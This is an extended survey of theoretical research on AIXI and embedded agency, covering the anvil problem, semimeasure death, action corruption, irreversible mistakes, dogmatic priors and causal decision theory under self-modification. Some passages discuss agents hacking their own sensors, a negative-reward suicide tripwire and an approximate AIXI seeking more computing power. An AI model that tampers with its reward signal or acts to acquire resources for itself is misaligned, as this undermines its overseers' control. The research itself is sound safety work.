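Cyan argued that AIXI could learn the relevant physics without special training. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and some of them simulate a whole world containing a robot that predicts and acts almost exactly as AIXI does. As AIXI gets more data, it gives more weight to the programs that predict best. Since the world does contain such a robot, the accurate programs should include it, along with its sensors, its motors and the physical laws by which an anvil would crush them. AIXI could then predict that its decisions will stop having effects once the motors are broken.

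Bensinger expected that for every program that treats the robot's brain as an ordinary object, a simpler one would fit the same past data but predict something non-naturalistic after the anvil falls. Cyan had the opposite intuition. The laws of physics apply to all matter alike, so a program in which smashing one particular lump of matter sets a mind free needs an exception for that lump. If the exception took 15 bits to write, it would make the program about 33,000 times less probable.

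Another commenter, itaibn0, pointed out that every program to which AIXI gives substantial weight must single out that lump anyway, because AIXI's percepts come from it and its actions go into it. Cyan answered that a program can specify where the robot is, a fact AIXI can learn, without adding a false exemption from physics, which would take extra bits. Cyan seems to be right about simplicity, at least once AIXI has seen enough of the world to learn its laws.

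The argument is weaker for actions. In Hutter's formula, each program receives AIXI's actions as input. However detailed the simulated robot is, its next action comes from outside the program and does not depend on the state of the simulated brain. The next action still arrives even if a laser cuts that brain in half. Cyan noticed this in a later discussion with Soares and others and conceded the point, but became unsure again after reading Hutter more closely. Bensinger said that AIXI can consider every way the world could be, but not every way AIXI could be located in the world.

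V_V found a partial way round this. A program can ignore its input, so AIXI's hypotheses include worlds in which only its next action has any effect. A part of the program called AGENT computes all later actions from the simulated brain. If AIXI uses its one action to drop an anvil on AGENT, the reward falls, so AIXI has a reason not to do it. AGENT can only be a computable approximation of AIXI, but that may be good enough.

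These programs have little weight. Alex Mennen, who took part in the discussion with Soares, objected that such a program has to specify both an approximation of AIXI and the moment when control passes to it. Until that moment, a shorter program without the handover would predict equally well. V_V accepted that an agent would find it hard to learn to trust these programs in a world where some mistakes are irreversible. People seem to manage through inborn expectations and teaching, and V_V thought that something similar might work for AIXI. Cyan's argument therefore doesn't remove the need for a designer or teacher to guide the agent.

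### One agent on several machines

An agent on a single computer cannot survive its own destruction to learn from it. To get around this, itaibn0 imagined AIXI running on several machines in different places that share all their data. Suppose there are machines in five cities and the one in New York is destroyed. AIXI can no longer see or do anything there, although reports from elsewhere show that New York still exists. After a few such losses, the data fit a simple rule that AIXI can neither see nor act where it has no machine. AIXI can then represent, without any concept of death, the prediction that losing all five machines would leave it with blank percepts and no influence anywhere.

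A commenter called lmm asked why AIXI would care about losing machines. It might notice that its goals were easier to achieve in cities that still had a machine, but it could not tell a part of itself from a helpful ally. In reply, itaibn0 said that AIXI has fine control over its own machines, because their actions match its output, but not over an ordinary ally. If an ally always told AIXI the truth and did whatever it asked, AIXI would be right to value that ally as it values a part of itself. If losing machines did not make its goals harder to achieve, even a naturalised agent would have no reason to mind losing them.

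The example is a good answer to the claim that a Cartesian agent could never learn to protect its hardware. However, itaibn0 offered it only for the case where machines are destroyed, and set aside the case where someone cuts the cables between them, which would split the agent in two. AIXI would also lose only sensors and actuators and never see its own reasoning get worse, because one surviving machine is enough to carry on the whole computation. It therefore learns nothing about how a damaged or faster processor would change its choices, which it would need to know to improve itself.

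### Goals about the world

The repairs so far do not change AIXI's goal, which is to get a high number on its reward channel. *Universal agents and utility functions* compares this to a screen of bars that AIXI tries to make as high as possible, without connecting them to any pattern in the world. The post replaces the reward with a utility function, which assigns a value to every possible history of the agent. Mennen objected that a history contains only what the agent does and sees. The function could penalise actions that look like tampering with the sensors, but the agent would exploit any flaw in the penalty.

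Mennen's own proposal, in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, starts from the observation that the world's program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens. In Hutter's formula, the total reward stands in front of the sum over programs. All the programs in that sum produce the same percepts and therefore the same rewards, so the total can move inside the sum without changing the result. Once it is there, a utility function *u* that examines the program itself can take its place:

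$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 \dots o_m} u(q,\, a_1 \dots a_m)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Two programs can now show the agent identical pictures and get different scores. For example, *u* can be high when *q* describes a factory full of paperclips and low when *q* describes an empty factory with a photograph of paperclips taped to the camera. Mennen concludes that the agent has no incentive to deceive itself.

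The formula needs an extra condition when the agent's life has no last step. Mennen gives the example of an agent whose utility is 1 − 1/*n* if it first outputs a 1 at step *n*, and zero if it never does. The agent can always get slightly more utility by waiting another step, so it waits forever and gets zero. Mennen rules out such cases by requiring that as sequences of actions approach a given sequence, their utilities approach the utility of that sequence.

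Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, also argues that an agent can avoid self-delusion if its utility function is defined over its model of the environment. To stop the agent from altering people so that they approve of whatever it does, he proposes that it judge outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. The commenter jimrandomh went further, saying that an agent with goals over a world model could find itself in that model, which would remove the self-modelling problem. That seems too optimistic, since Hibbard proposes a separate framework for agents that model themselves so that they can work out the value to them of additional computing resources.

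Bensinger was not sure that a dualist agent would apply such goals sensibly. He worried that a paperclip-making agent with access to its own camera might treat hacking the camera as a godlike power to edit reality, as if Alice could fill Everett's work tape with paperclips by changing the part that represents her own hardware. Mennen's formula offers some protection, because the agent would make this mistake only if changing the camera also changed the factory in its most probable programs, and ordinary experience with faulty cameras should make such programs less probable. Changing the goal repairs preference solipsism, but the ontology identification problem remains, and the boundary is unchanged because the actions still come from outside the program.

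### Building on AIXI

Wyeth thinks that the philosophical problems with AIXI are overstated and that theories of embedded agency should build on it. Much of the critics' case is informal, which is one reason to be cautious about it. Wyeth and Hutter studied whether AIXI fails as an embedded agent in 2025 because Wyeth could find no solid formal proof that it does. Some of their results supported the critics' case, and others weakened it.

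Wyeth accepts that AIXI in its most straightforward form may eventually destroy itself, and does not claim that the original AIXI is safe. Wyeth also does not think that anyone has a fully satisfying theory of embedded agency, or that the requirements for one are clear enough to have a single answer. But Wyeth considers studying variations on AIXI the most promising path, and is surprised that they have not received more attention. He guesses that people in the rationalist community, where much of this debate took place, have a contrarian streak that leads them to reject a whole paradigm at the first sign of a philosophical limitation.

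Wyeth expects relatively minor variations to succeed in practice with a little guidance early in development, but sets aside limits on computing power. This is a large exception because every physical machine has such limits, and the critics' argument about self-improvement depends on them. Wyeth suggests that an approximation of AIXI might come to treat its past mistakes as interference with its actions and seek more computing power to reduce them. Wyeth has not been able to prove this.

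## Can a Cartesian agent learn that it can be damaged or destroyed?

Bensinger illustrates immortalism, the first of AIXI's three symptoms, with a robot that runs AIXI on an impossibly powerful computer. Its owners reward it for scientific exploration, it outdoes every human scientist, and they let it design its own experiments. One of these experiments is to let an anvil fall on its own head. Bensinger traces this mistake to the way AIXI assigns probabilities to programs, not to a lack of intelligence or computing power.

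### The cost of an ending

Suppose a program has predicted every percept so far and would go on printing percepts after the anvil lands. A version that stops when the anvil lands needs extra instructions to recognise that moment and halt. If these take 20 bits, the halting version gets about a millionth of the original program's weight (1/1,048,576), because AIXI halves a program's weight for each bit of length.

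These two programs agree about every percept before the anvil falls, so no earlier data changes the ratio between their weights, and AIXI would not survive the first event that could. When programs disagree sooner, AIXI can often overcome odds like these, because a program that starts 20 bits behind catches up after 20 percepts that it gave twice the probability its rival did. If AIXI has at most 1,000 units of reward still to come, the risk of losing them to the anvil lowers its expected reward by less than a thousandth of a unit, so any experiment with a larger expected gain looks worthwhile.

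AIXI's expectations about what it would see after the blow depend on its past. *The Problem with AIXI* suggests that a robot raised in a laboratory would expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If it had noticed that grit sometimes collects on its lens, it might expect a clearer view once the camera was gone.

Bensinger thought that some non-halting program would always be simpler than the halting one. When a reader asked why, another suggested a proof in which the machine's halting state is deleted and every step that led there is redirected to some other state. The new machine is simpler, and it behaves identically on all the data so far because the old one had not reached its halting state. However, this proof measures simplicity by the size of a machine's state diagram, while AIXI uses the length of a program for one fixed universal machine, and halting may add little to that length.

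### A symbol for death

Xia, AIXI's fictional defender, tries several ways to represent death in AIXI's hypothesis class. AIXI usually sums rewards only up to a fixed last step, and Xia argues that not caring about anything later is equivalent to being dead. Rob answers that the programmer sets that step in advance, whereas an anvil can fall at any time. Xia then proposes deleting every hypothesis in which good rewards continue after percepts that reliably signal imminent death. But the programmer would need a list of every pixel pattern a webcam might record just before a fatal accident.

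A seemingly easier approach is to add a third symbol, 2, to percepts made of 0s and 1s, and call it DEATH. Rob objects that the name has no effect, since AIXI would predict a 2 as it predicts any other symbol and then predict more 0s and 1s. Xia therefore deletes every hypothesis in which anything other than DEATH follows DEATH. Xia adds that the designer might as well allow programs that halt, which have the same effect and resemble real death more closely. But these hypotheses still need the extra bits, and an AIXI that has seen only 0s and 1s has no reason to expect its first 2 when the anvil lands.

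Xia replies with a number series. After 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor should seriously consider 2 followed by endless 0s, although it has never seen a 0. Rob says death is more like the word "pineapple" appearing in a list of numbers. Xia gives the good answer that expecting endless 0s would be enough, since an AIXI that expected no reward after the anvil would leave the anvil alone, whether or not it had a concept of ending. Rob then argues that AIXI's history up to that moment will be irregular, with every run of 0s followed by a 1 and every punishment coming to an end, rather than a smooth decline to zero. Similarly, a person whose toaster has burned them all morning has no reason to think that making toast will end the universe.

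Rob may be right about a predictor that looks only for patterns in raw percepts, but AIXI's programs can also simulate a world that contains the robot's camera, as Cyan argued. Such a program needs no special instruction to predict that a crushed camera will send a constant blank signal. An anonymous AIXI researcher who replied to Bensinger saw no real difference between an end to percepts and a fixed blank percept with a fixed low reward, which AIXI can represent. The 20-bit penalty is therefore most convincing for an AIXI that knows little physics. If AIXI knows a lot of physics, a program that predicts a normal view after the camera breaks may need the extra bits instead.

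AIXI might also learn that it can be destroyed by observing the destruction of other agents. One reader of the dialogue imagined several copies of AIXItl in a room with mirrors and cameras, each able to read the others' percepts and rewards through a cable. The shortest explanation of all these data might compute every copy by the same rules, including the copy doing the explaining. If someone then dropped an anvil on one copy, the others could read the garbage it sent and would have a reason to avoid anvils. An earlier reply to a simpler version of this idea was that a survivor's own percepts don't stop when its twin's do, so it has merely received another input. That is true, but the survivor could learn of the danger without experiencing death if it had a rule that covers both machines. It is unclear whether AIXItl would find such a rule, because none of its programs has time to run a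 full copy of AIXItl.

### Reading the missing probability as death

Solomonoff's distribution already includes programs that stop producing output, although the dialogue treats halting programs as something a designer would have to add. A designer cannot exclude them, because no algorithm can tell which programs will produce output forever. These programs make the distribution a semimeasure, meaning that its probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying.

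Suppose AIXI is considering whether to pull a lever. Its hypotheses give a probability of 0.6 to seeing a green light next and 0.3 to seeing a red one, and no other percept is possible. These add up to 0.9, and the missing 0.1 comes from programs that print nothing after AIXI pulls the lever. AIXI's policy is a rule for choosing an action after a percept, so if no percept arrives, it takes no further action, which Martin and colleagues call death.

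They prove that it is equivalent to a "death state" in which the agent gets the same percept and zero reward forever, whatever it does. If the lever instead leads to this state with probability 0.1, every policy has exactly the same value as before. For example, if living on is worth 10 units of reward after either light, pulling the lever is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 in both versions. The agent behaves as though death gave zero reward, although no designer chose that value.

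The zero stays fixed when a designer shifts the other rewards. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the designer subtracts 1 from each. With ordinary probabilities this would not affect the agent's choices, because every option would lose the same amount. With a semimeasure, an agent that stays alive now collects negative rewards, while one that dies collects nothing more. Martin and colleagues prove two results for an agent that already knows its environment:

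- If rewards are never negative, it will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided that some other action has a value above zero.
- If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available.

They tentatively suggest using this as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that designing a reasonably safe way for it to self-destruct would be a significant challenge.

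AIXI does not know its environment, so its estimate of the danger changes with experience. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses that differ only in the chance of death at each step, which is 0.1 under one and zero under the other. Each step that AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9, so they are about 0.35 to 1 after 10 steps and 1 to 194 after 50. The odds fall even if the danger is real, because the only evidence for the dangerous hypothesis would be AIXI's own death. Martin and colleagues prove that in any computable environment, the estimated chance of death tends to zero along the path that a surviving AIXI actually follows.

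Such an AIXI expects to live forever, but it may still believe that some actions would kill it. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with one safe action and one that amounts to jumping off a cliff. An AIXI that never jumps gets no evidence about jumping, so it can go on believing that a jump would kill it. An AIXI that takes risks and survives them stops believing that they could kill it, although a risk-taking agent needs that belief most.

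### Death or ignorance?

None of this guarantees that the missing probability appears where the agent might die. A program may stop because the robot it simulates has been crushed, or because of a quirk in its code unrelated to the robot. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. For AIXI to expect the anvil to kill it, programs that stop when the anvil lands would need a large share of the weight, which brings back the dispute about extra bits. So although AIXI's hypothesis class includes death, AIXI may not associate death with anvils.

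A designer can also remove the shortfall by dividing 0.6 and 0.3 by their total, which gives about 0.67 and 0.33. Researchers call this step-by-step correction Solomonoff normalisation. An agent that uses it assigns zero probability to this kind of death.

Wyeth and Hutter explore a different reading, in which the missing 0.1 represents ignorance. The programs that have stopped make no prediction, so their 0.1 could belong to green, red or any mixture of the two. The probability of green then lies between 0.6 and 0.7. One way to choose under this uncertainty is to judge each policy by its worst case, which the Choquet integral calculates.

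If rewards can be zero but never negative, both readings give the same values, because the worst possible future is zero reward forever, which is worth the same as death. The values can differ when every reward is positive. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent repeatedly chooses action 1 or action 2 and receives that number as its reward. Each time it chooses 2, there is an even chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step *t* is multiplied by 2^(−*t*), so later rewards count for less.

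| Policy | Value if an ending is death | Worst-case value if an ending is ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always choose 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If an ending is death, the agent should choose the safe action, action 1. If the agent instead treats the ending as ignorance, it assumes that it will get a reward of at least 1 at every later step, because no percept in this environment carries a lower reward. It therefore prefers action 2, even though it judges by the worst case. A semimeasure makes the agent avoid death only if the designer also interprets the shortfall as death and sets the rewards so that death is bad.

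### Recomputing past choices

Damage can also change what an agent does without stopping it. Action corruption is interference that makes the action carried out differ from the one the agent's policy selected. People who have electrodes put in their brains can observe that their behaviour changes and infer that their thinking is physical. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could make the same discovery. They then realised that they were using different definitions of what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen.

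If AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest expected reward from the start of its life, the definition covers only histories that this policy could produce, so it doesn't specify what AIXI should do after an electrode has made it take an action the policy would not have chosen. One option, which Hutter's one-line formula implies, is to take the recorded actions as given and choose the best action from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. The friend's bad moves are no evidence about whether the game can interfere with the player. An AIXI of this kind would treat the actions the electrode caused in the same way, and so would learn nothing about electrodes from them.

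Wyeth's repair is to have AIXI recompute its own past choices. This is possible because AIXI's policy is deterministic once it has a fixed rule for breaking ties. The repaired agent works as follows:

1. Discard the record of past actions but keep the percepts.
2. Work out which action AIXI would have chosen at the first step.
3. Combine that action with the first percept, and work out which action AIXI would have chosen next. Repeat this up to the present.
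4. Choose the next action as if the recomputed actions were the ones in the record.

If π is AIXI's policy and *e* stands for the percepts, the recomputed action at step *t* is

$$a^*_t := \pi(a^*_1 e_1 \dots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

Suppose AIXI selects "left", but a technician is holding a magnet near its processor and the robot's arm swings right. A camera shows both the magnet and the arm.

| Version of AIXI | Action in its history | What the camera shows | What it can learn |
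|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the record | Right | The arm swings right | Nothing unusual happened |
| Recomputes its choices | Left | The arm swings right | A magnet near the processor can reverse the arm |

Wyeth has proved a theorem about the repaired agent. Let μ be the true environment, and let *f* be the rule by which interference replaces selected actions with other ones. Now imagine a second environment, μ_f, that has the interference built in. It takes the selected action, alters it according to *f*, and then responds as μ would. The theorem states that the repaired agent, acting in μ with *f* interfering, has the same probability of receiving any given sequence of percepts as an undisturbed AIXI acting in μ_f. Because rewards are part of percepts, the expected rewards are also equal:

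$$V_{\mu}^{\,f \circ \pi_{\text{off}}} = V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi}$$

Here π_off is the repaired policy, and *f* ∘ π_off is that policy with its actions altered by the interference. If both μ and *f* are computable, so is μ_f, and AIXI can learn about it as it would about any other environment. The anonymous AIXI researcher had similarly argued, informally, that if the right arm moves when AIXI selects the left, AIXI can treat this as a fact about a slightly different world.

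The theorem shows that corruption is no worse for the repaired agent than an external hazard is for AIXI. It doesn't show that either agent will survive, since an ordinary AIXI can also enter a trap.

### Harmless tampering before a fatal risk

Wyeth uses an informal argument to apply the theorem to the anvil problem. Before the robot has powerful actuators, engineers give AIXI plenty of data about the outside world and tamper with its processor in harmless ways, such as warming it, lowering its voltage or holding a magnet to it. Each time, AIXI's actions go wrong in the way the laws of physics imply. AIXI already needs those laws to predict everything else, so treating the processor as one more object that obeys them takes few extra bits. The same laws imply that dropping an anvil on the processor would permanently corrupt AIXI's actions, perhaps with zero reward forever after, so AIXI would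 have a strong reason not to do it.

This partly answers the original objection, because earlier data now counts against some of the dangerous programs. A program that exempts the processor from physics has already failed to predict the effects of the magnet. But the data still fits a program in which all interference eventually wears off, because all the harmless tampering did. That program would need an exception to physics for a crushed processor, which should make it longer, but nobody has calculated by how much.

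Even the repaired AIXI cannot represent its choices as something the processor produces. It can learn only that the processor's state affects whether its choices are carried out. Wyeth thinks it would not go further and conclude that the processor does everything and its own choices do nothing. Predicting the processor's output from its physics is very difficult, whereas AIXI knows its recomputed choice with certainty, and that choice matches the robot's movements whenever nobody is interfering. The hypothesis that its choices matter therefore predicts better when nobody is interfering, which is exactly when they do matter.

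In *Anvil Problem*, Fox reports the argument that redefining AIXI's behaviour in this way may solve the problem in practice. That caution seems right, because the repair has limits. The robot has to survive long enough to learn, so it needs careful guidance early on, perhaps with pain signals. It must also recompute every earlier choice, which multiplies the work at step *t* by about *t*.

Physical machines can only approximate AIXI, which creates a further difficulty. As an approximation improves, the action it now computes for a past step may differ from the one it selected at the time. Its old mistakes would then look like corruption. Wyeth has not been able to prove how it would respond, because it may be unstable as it converges.

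The repair also doesn't cover upgrades. Engineers can show AIXI what happens when its processor works less well, and it can extrapolate to more severe impairment, but they can't show it in advance how it would choose with a processor ten times as capable. A commenter argued that an approximation of AIXI could predict the effects of losing computing capacity but could not accurately model a large gain. Wyeth agreed that gains in intelligence may be harder to understand than losses.

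### Mistakes that cannot be undone

V_V thought that the anvil problem was unrelated to whether an agent can represent itself, because any agent that learns by trial and error can destroy itself if some of its errors are permanent. People know not to cut off a finger without having to try it, which V_V attributed to knowledge hard-coded in the brain. Bensinger replied that people also learn from what happens to others.

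*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the general difficulty with its "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Whichever action it picks, it fails in the world where the rewards are swapped. If it tosses a coin, it fails half the time in both worlds. A naturalised agent would do no better, because it could know exactly how its own hardware works and still not know which action to choose.

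More exploration can make things worse. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, an "asymptotically optimal" agent will eventually be either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning unable to destroy itself. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected reward approaches the best it could still achieve from its current position. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment gives nearly maximal reward forever.

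The agent can never stop testing alternatives, since an untested plan might turn out to be better. If it keeps getting opportunities to do something that has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, it will try this repeatedly, and its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%. The definition of optimality does not penalise this outcome, because an agent in a trap counts as optimal if no other policy could do better from there.

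AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in this sense, because it explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward. The anonymous researcher called this a blessing, since it makes AIXI easier to keep out of danger than designs that explore more. For the same reason, AIXI may never discover that a plan it wrongly dismissed is the best one.

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is final. Cohen and colleagues warn that an algorithm designed under this assumption may fail catastrophically in the real world. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor who can choose actions on its behalf, and it defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. In a simple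 simulated environment with permanent mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

Plaut and colleagues prove a related result for environments with infinitely many states, where an agent may never see exactly the same situation twice. Their agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations and applies what it learns to similar ones. Over time, both its average shortfall from the mentor's reward and the rate at which it asks for help go to zero. But progress may be slow if situations can differ in many ways. Their bound on the total shortfall after *T* steps grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions along which situations vary. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average shortfall would take about four million times as many steps.

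A mentor may also be expensive or unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act. It argues that optimism about unknown actions makes sense only if later gains can make up for early mistakes, and that otherwise the agent should prefer inaction when it lacks evidence. This helps only if doing nothing is safe, which it would not be for a robot stopped on a railway line.

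## Would a flawed reasoner recognise and correct its own flaw?

Wyeth worked out that AIXI should recompute its past choices. An agent as intelligent as AIXI might still fail to find such a repair for itself, because it has to judge any change to its reasoning by the reasoning it already has, and a flaw in that reasoning can distort the judgement. It could demand a proof that its rewritten self will reason soundly, or try the new version out first, but it would still have to use its existing reasoning to decide what counts as a proof or a successful trial.

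The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea, without ever putting into dry dock. They can replace any plank, but only while they stand on the others. They could eventually renew the whole ship this way if most of it is sound. But if their only ruler is bent, each new plank will be the wrong length and still look right when they measure it.

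### Expecting the opposite of the past

Yudkowsky, in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, describes minds whose ruler is bent in this way. Most people expect whatever has happened often to happen again. Laplace's rule of succession turns this habit into a formula. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

After 98 successes in 98 trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 99/100 that the next trial will succeed. Yudkowsky's imagined minds swap successes and failures in the formula, so they give 1/100. When asked why they keep using a method that never seems to work, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!"

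The reply follows from their own arithmetic. The reversed rule gave even odds on the first of those 98 trials, then wrongly favoured failure on the other 97. Laplace's rule gives a method with that record a 1/99 chance of being right next time, but the reversed rule gives it 98/99, and minds that use the reversed rule grow more confident in it with each further failure.

They are stuck only because they also use the reversed rule to judge rules. Suppose a reasoner predicts trials with the reversed rule but compares rules in the ordinary way, by how probable each one made the results. After *n* successes in a row, Laplace's rule gives the run a probability of 1/(*n* + 1), and the reversed rule gives it 1/(*n* + 1)!, which is *n*! times smaller. If the reasoner started out a billion to one against Laplace's rule, 13 successes would change its mind, because 13! is about 6 billion. A very bad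 rule does little lasting harm if the reasoner has a sound way to compare it with others and gives a better one some initial probability.

Yudkowsky advises people to question their brains and their principles using all the reasoning ability they now have, and to change whatever fails. He doesn't think anyone can escape the circle by reasoning from nothing. His example is people who lose their religion. While still believers, they notice that their prayers go unanswered or that the story of creation makes no sense on its own terms. They do this without first emptying their minds to assess their beliefs from outside.

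People can use their own reasoning to correct its flaws because their minds were roughly right to begin with. Natural selection would have quickly eliminated brains that reversed the lessons of experience. Yudkowsky accepts that most minds generated at random would still be wrong after they had made their beliefs consistent. Natural selection has not shaped artificial agents. Their designers can test them and discard versions that fail, but only in situations the designers think of.

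### Beliefs that an agent never tests

AIXI compares its hypotheses in the ordinary way, so it can't have the reversed reasoner's problem in that form. But its starting weights depend on program lengths, which depend on the universal machine that runs the programs, much as the length of a text depends on its language. For pure prediction, the choice of machine matters little, because it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an agent that acts on its predictions has no such guarantee.

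They construct what they call a dogmatic prior, a set of starting weights that makes AIXI stick to an arbitrary policy:

1. Choose any policy π that a program can carry out, such as "never move".
2. Describe an environment ν that behaves just as AIXI's usual mixture of hypotheses, ξ, predicts for as long as the agent follows π. After any departure from π, ν gives zero reward forever.
3. Replace the usual mixture with a new one that favours ν heavily but still gives every environment in AIXI's class some weight:

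$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here ε is a small positive number, and the best possible future has a value of 1. Suppose ε is 0.01. AIXI then starts out about 99% sure that moving would give it zero reward forever, so it values moving at no more than about 0.0099. If it expects even 0.02 from staying still, it will stay still, although crossing the room might actually be worth 0.9. While it stays still, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so the odds between them never change. AIXI gives up the policy only if it comes to expect almost no reward from it.

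Unlike the reversed reasoner, this AIXI doesn't misread its evidence. Its predictions about what it will observe may all come true, and it never gets the observation that would correct it. Extra computing power wouldn't help, since AIXI already calculates perfectly. Access to its own code wouldn't help either, because opening the code to change the prior would also depart from π. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores almost as low as any agent can on a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments.

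Their second construction, for an AIXI with a fixed lifetime, makes learning impossible in a different way. In its hypotheses, a fresh coin toss scrambles the meaning of each action, so what "left" did yesterday doesn't predict what it will do today. Every policy then looks equally good to AIXI, so it has no reason to prefer repairing its flaw to doing anything else. Leike and Hutter call this choice of machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime.

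Nobody would choose either prior on purpose. The proofs show that AIXI's definition allows this behaviour, but not that an ordinary choice of machine would produce it. The same mechanism can also protect AIXI by preserving its correct belief that jumping off a cliff would kill it, and AIXI can't distinguish that belief from a false one preserved in the same way. A designer can add exploration so that AIXI tests more of its beliefs, but this brings the fatal risks that Cohen, Catt and Hutter identified.

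### Relying on a better reasoner inside

Xia, AIXI's fictional defender, argues that AIXI doesn't need to correct its reasoning because it already contains better reasoners. Any naturalised agent that people could build would be computable, so one of the programs AIXI considers could make the same predictions. If those predictions were better, AIXI would give that program more weight and, in effect, rely on it. Xia adds that a large enough AIXItl contains a copy of Rob thinking about AIXItl.

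Rob replies that a machine that ran every possible program without comparing them would also contain a copy of him, but wouldn't benefit from it. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that an agent needs standards reasonable enough to pick out which program to defer to, and when.

AIXI's standard is success in predicting percepts, which works well when the better program also predicts ordinary data better. Suppose a naturalistic program is 200 bits longer than a cruder one but typically gives each percept a 1% higher probability. It will overtake the cruder program after about 14,000 percepts, which takes less than eight minutes at 30 camera frames per second.

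Rob is more worried about mimics, programs that make the same predictions as the naturalistic one until something alters the robot's processor. Cyan answers that a mimic needs extra bits to encode its exception to physics. This works if the naturalistic program predicts the processor from the same laws as everything else. But if a separate module predicts the effects of self-modification, the program's success in predicting the weather is no evidence for that module, because a shorter program without it would predict the weather equally well.

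Even a reliable program may have no opportunity to demonstrate its reliability. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of those it doesn't. If a program correctly recommends an upgrade that AIXI never tries, that advice never improves the program's record.

AIXI takes only predictions from its programs, so it will still plan as though its later choices will be perfect, however well the favoured program models brain damage. AIXItl is more promising because its programs are complete policies, so it could hand control to a naturalised one. However, it requires a proof that each program's claims are justified under AIXI's own weighting. If a program predicted a gain from a faster processor and that weighting didn't count the gain, claiming it would disqualify the program.

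So Rob's objection is weak where an agent would learn about itself just by modelling physics well. It is much stronger where the better program is better because of how it chooses, since accuracy in predicting percepts doesn't measure how well a program chooses.

### A reasoner that repairs only its future

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would, by its own standards, correct part of its fault and leave the rest. CDT recommends the action with the best expected effects. Its best-known difficulty is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box or the closed box plus $1,000. An accurate predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. CDT recommends taking both, because the choice can't affect the box's contents. An agent known to reason this way can expect $1,000,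 while one that takes only the closed box can expect $1,000,000.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask what a CDT agent would do about this if it could rewrite itself. Their agent will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Events happen in this order:

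1. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each copy has a chance to rewrite itself.
4. The copies play.

At the first step, the agent predicts that if it changes nothing, both copies will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, both copies will cooperate and it will get 2, so CDT recommends the rewrite. If the agent misses that chance, CDT recommends against the rewrite at the third step. The other copy's choice is now causally separate, so the agent assigns a fixed probability *p* to the other copy cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1. The agent has the same preferences and decision theory at both steps, but it rejects the repair at the third step because the copying has already happened.

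The same is true of predictions. The Arbital entry *Son of CDT* describes the successor that a CDT agent would write. The successor takes one box if the predictor examines the successor itself, but takes both if the predictor examined the parent and worked out from it what the successor would do. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) similarly finds that a causal agent will sign a contract committing it to take one box, but only before the prediction is made. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) observes that if the prediction is based on the agent's DNA at birth, any commitment the agent makes after birth comes too late.

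Soares and Fallenstein give an example of how expensive the unrepaired part could be. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy agent's original source code and can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent could rewrite itself to refuse, and a researcher who foresaw this would not release the virus. But the agent regards the researcher's prediction as independent of anything it does now. If the researcher has predicted payment, refusing would turn a loss of $100 million into one of $150 million. The agent therefore declines the rewrite, and might even spend $49 million to stop anyone from making the change.

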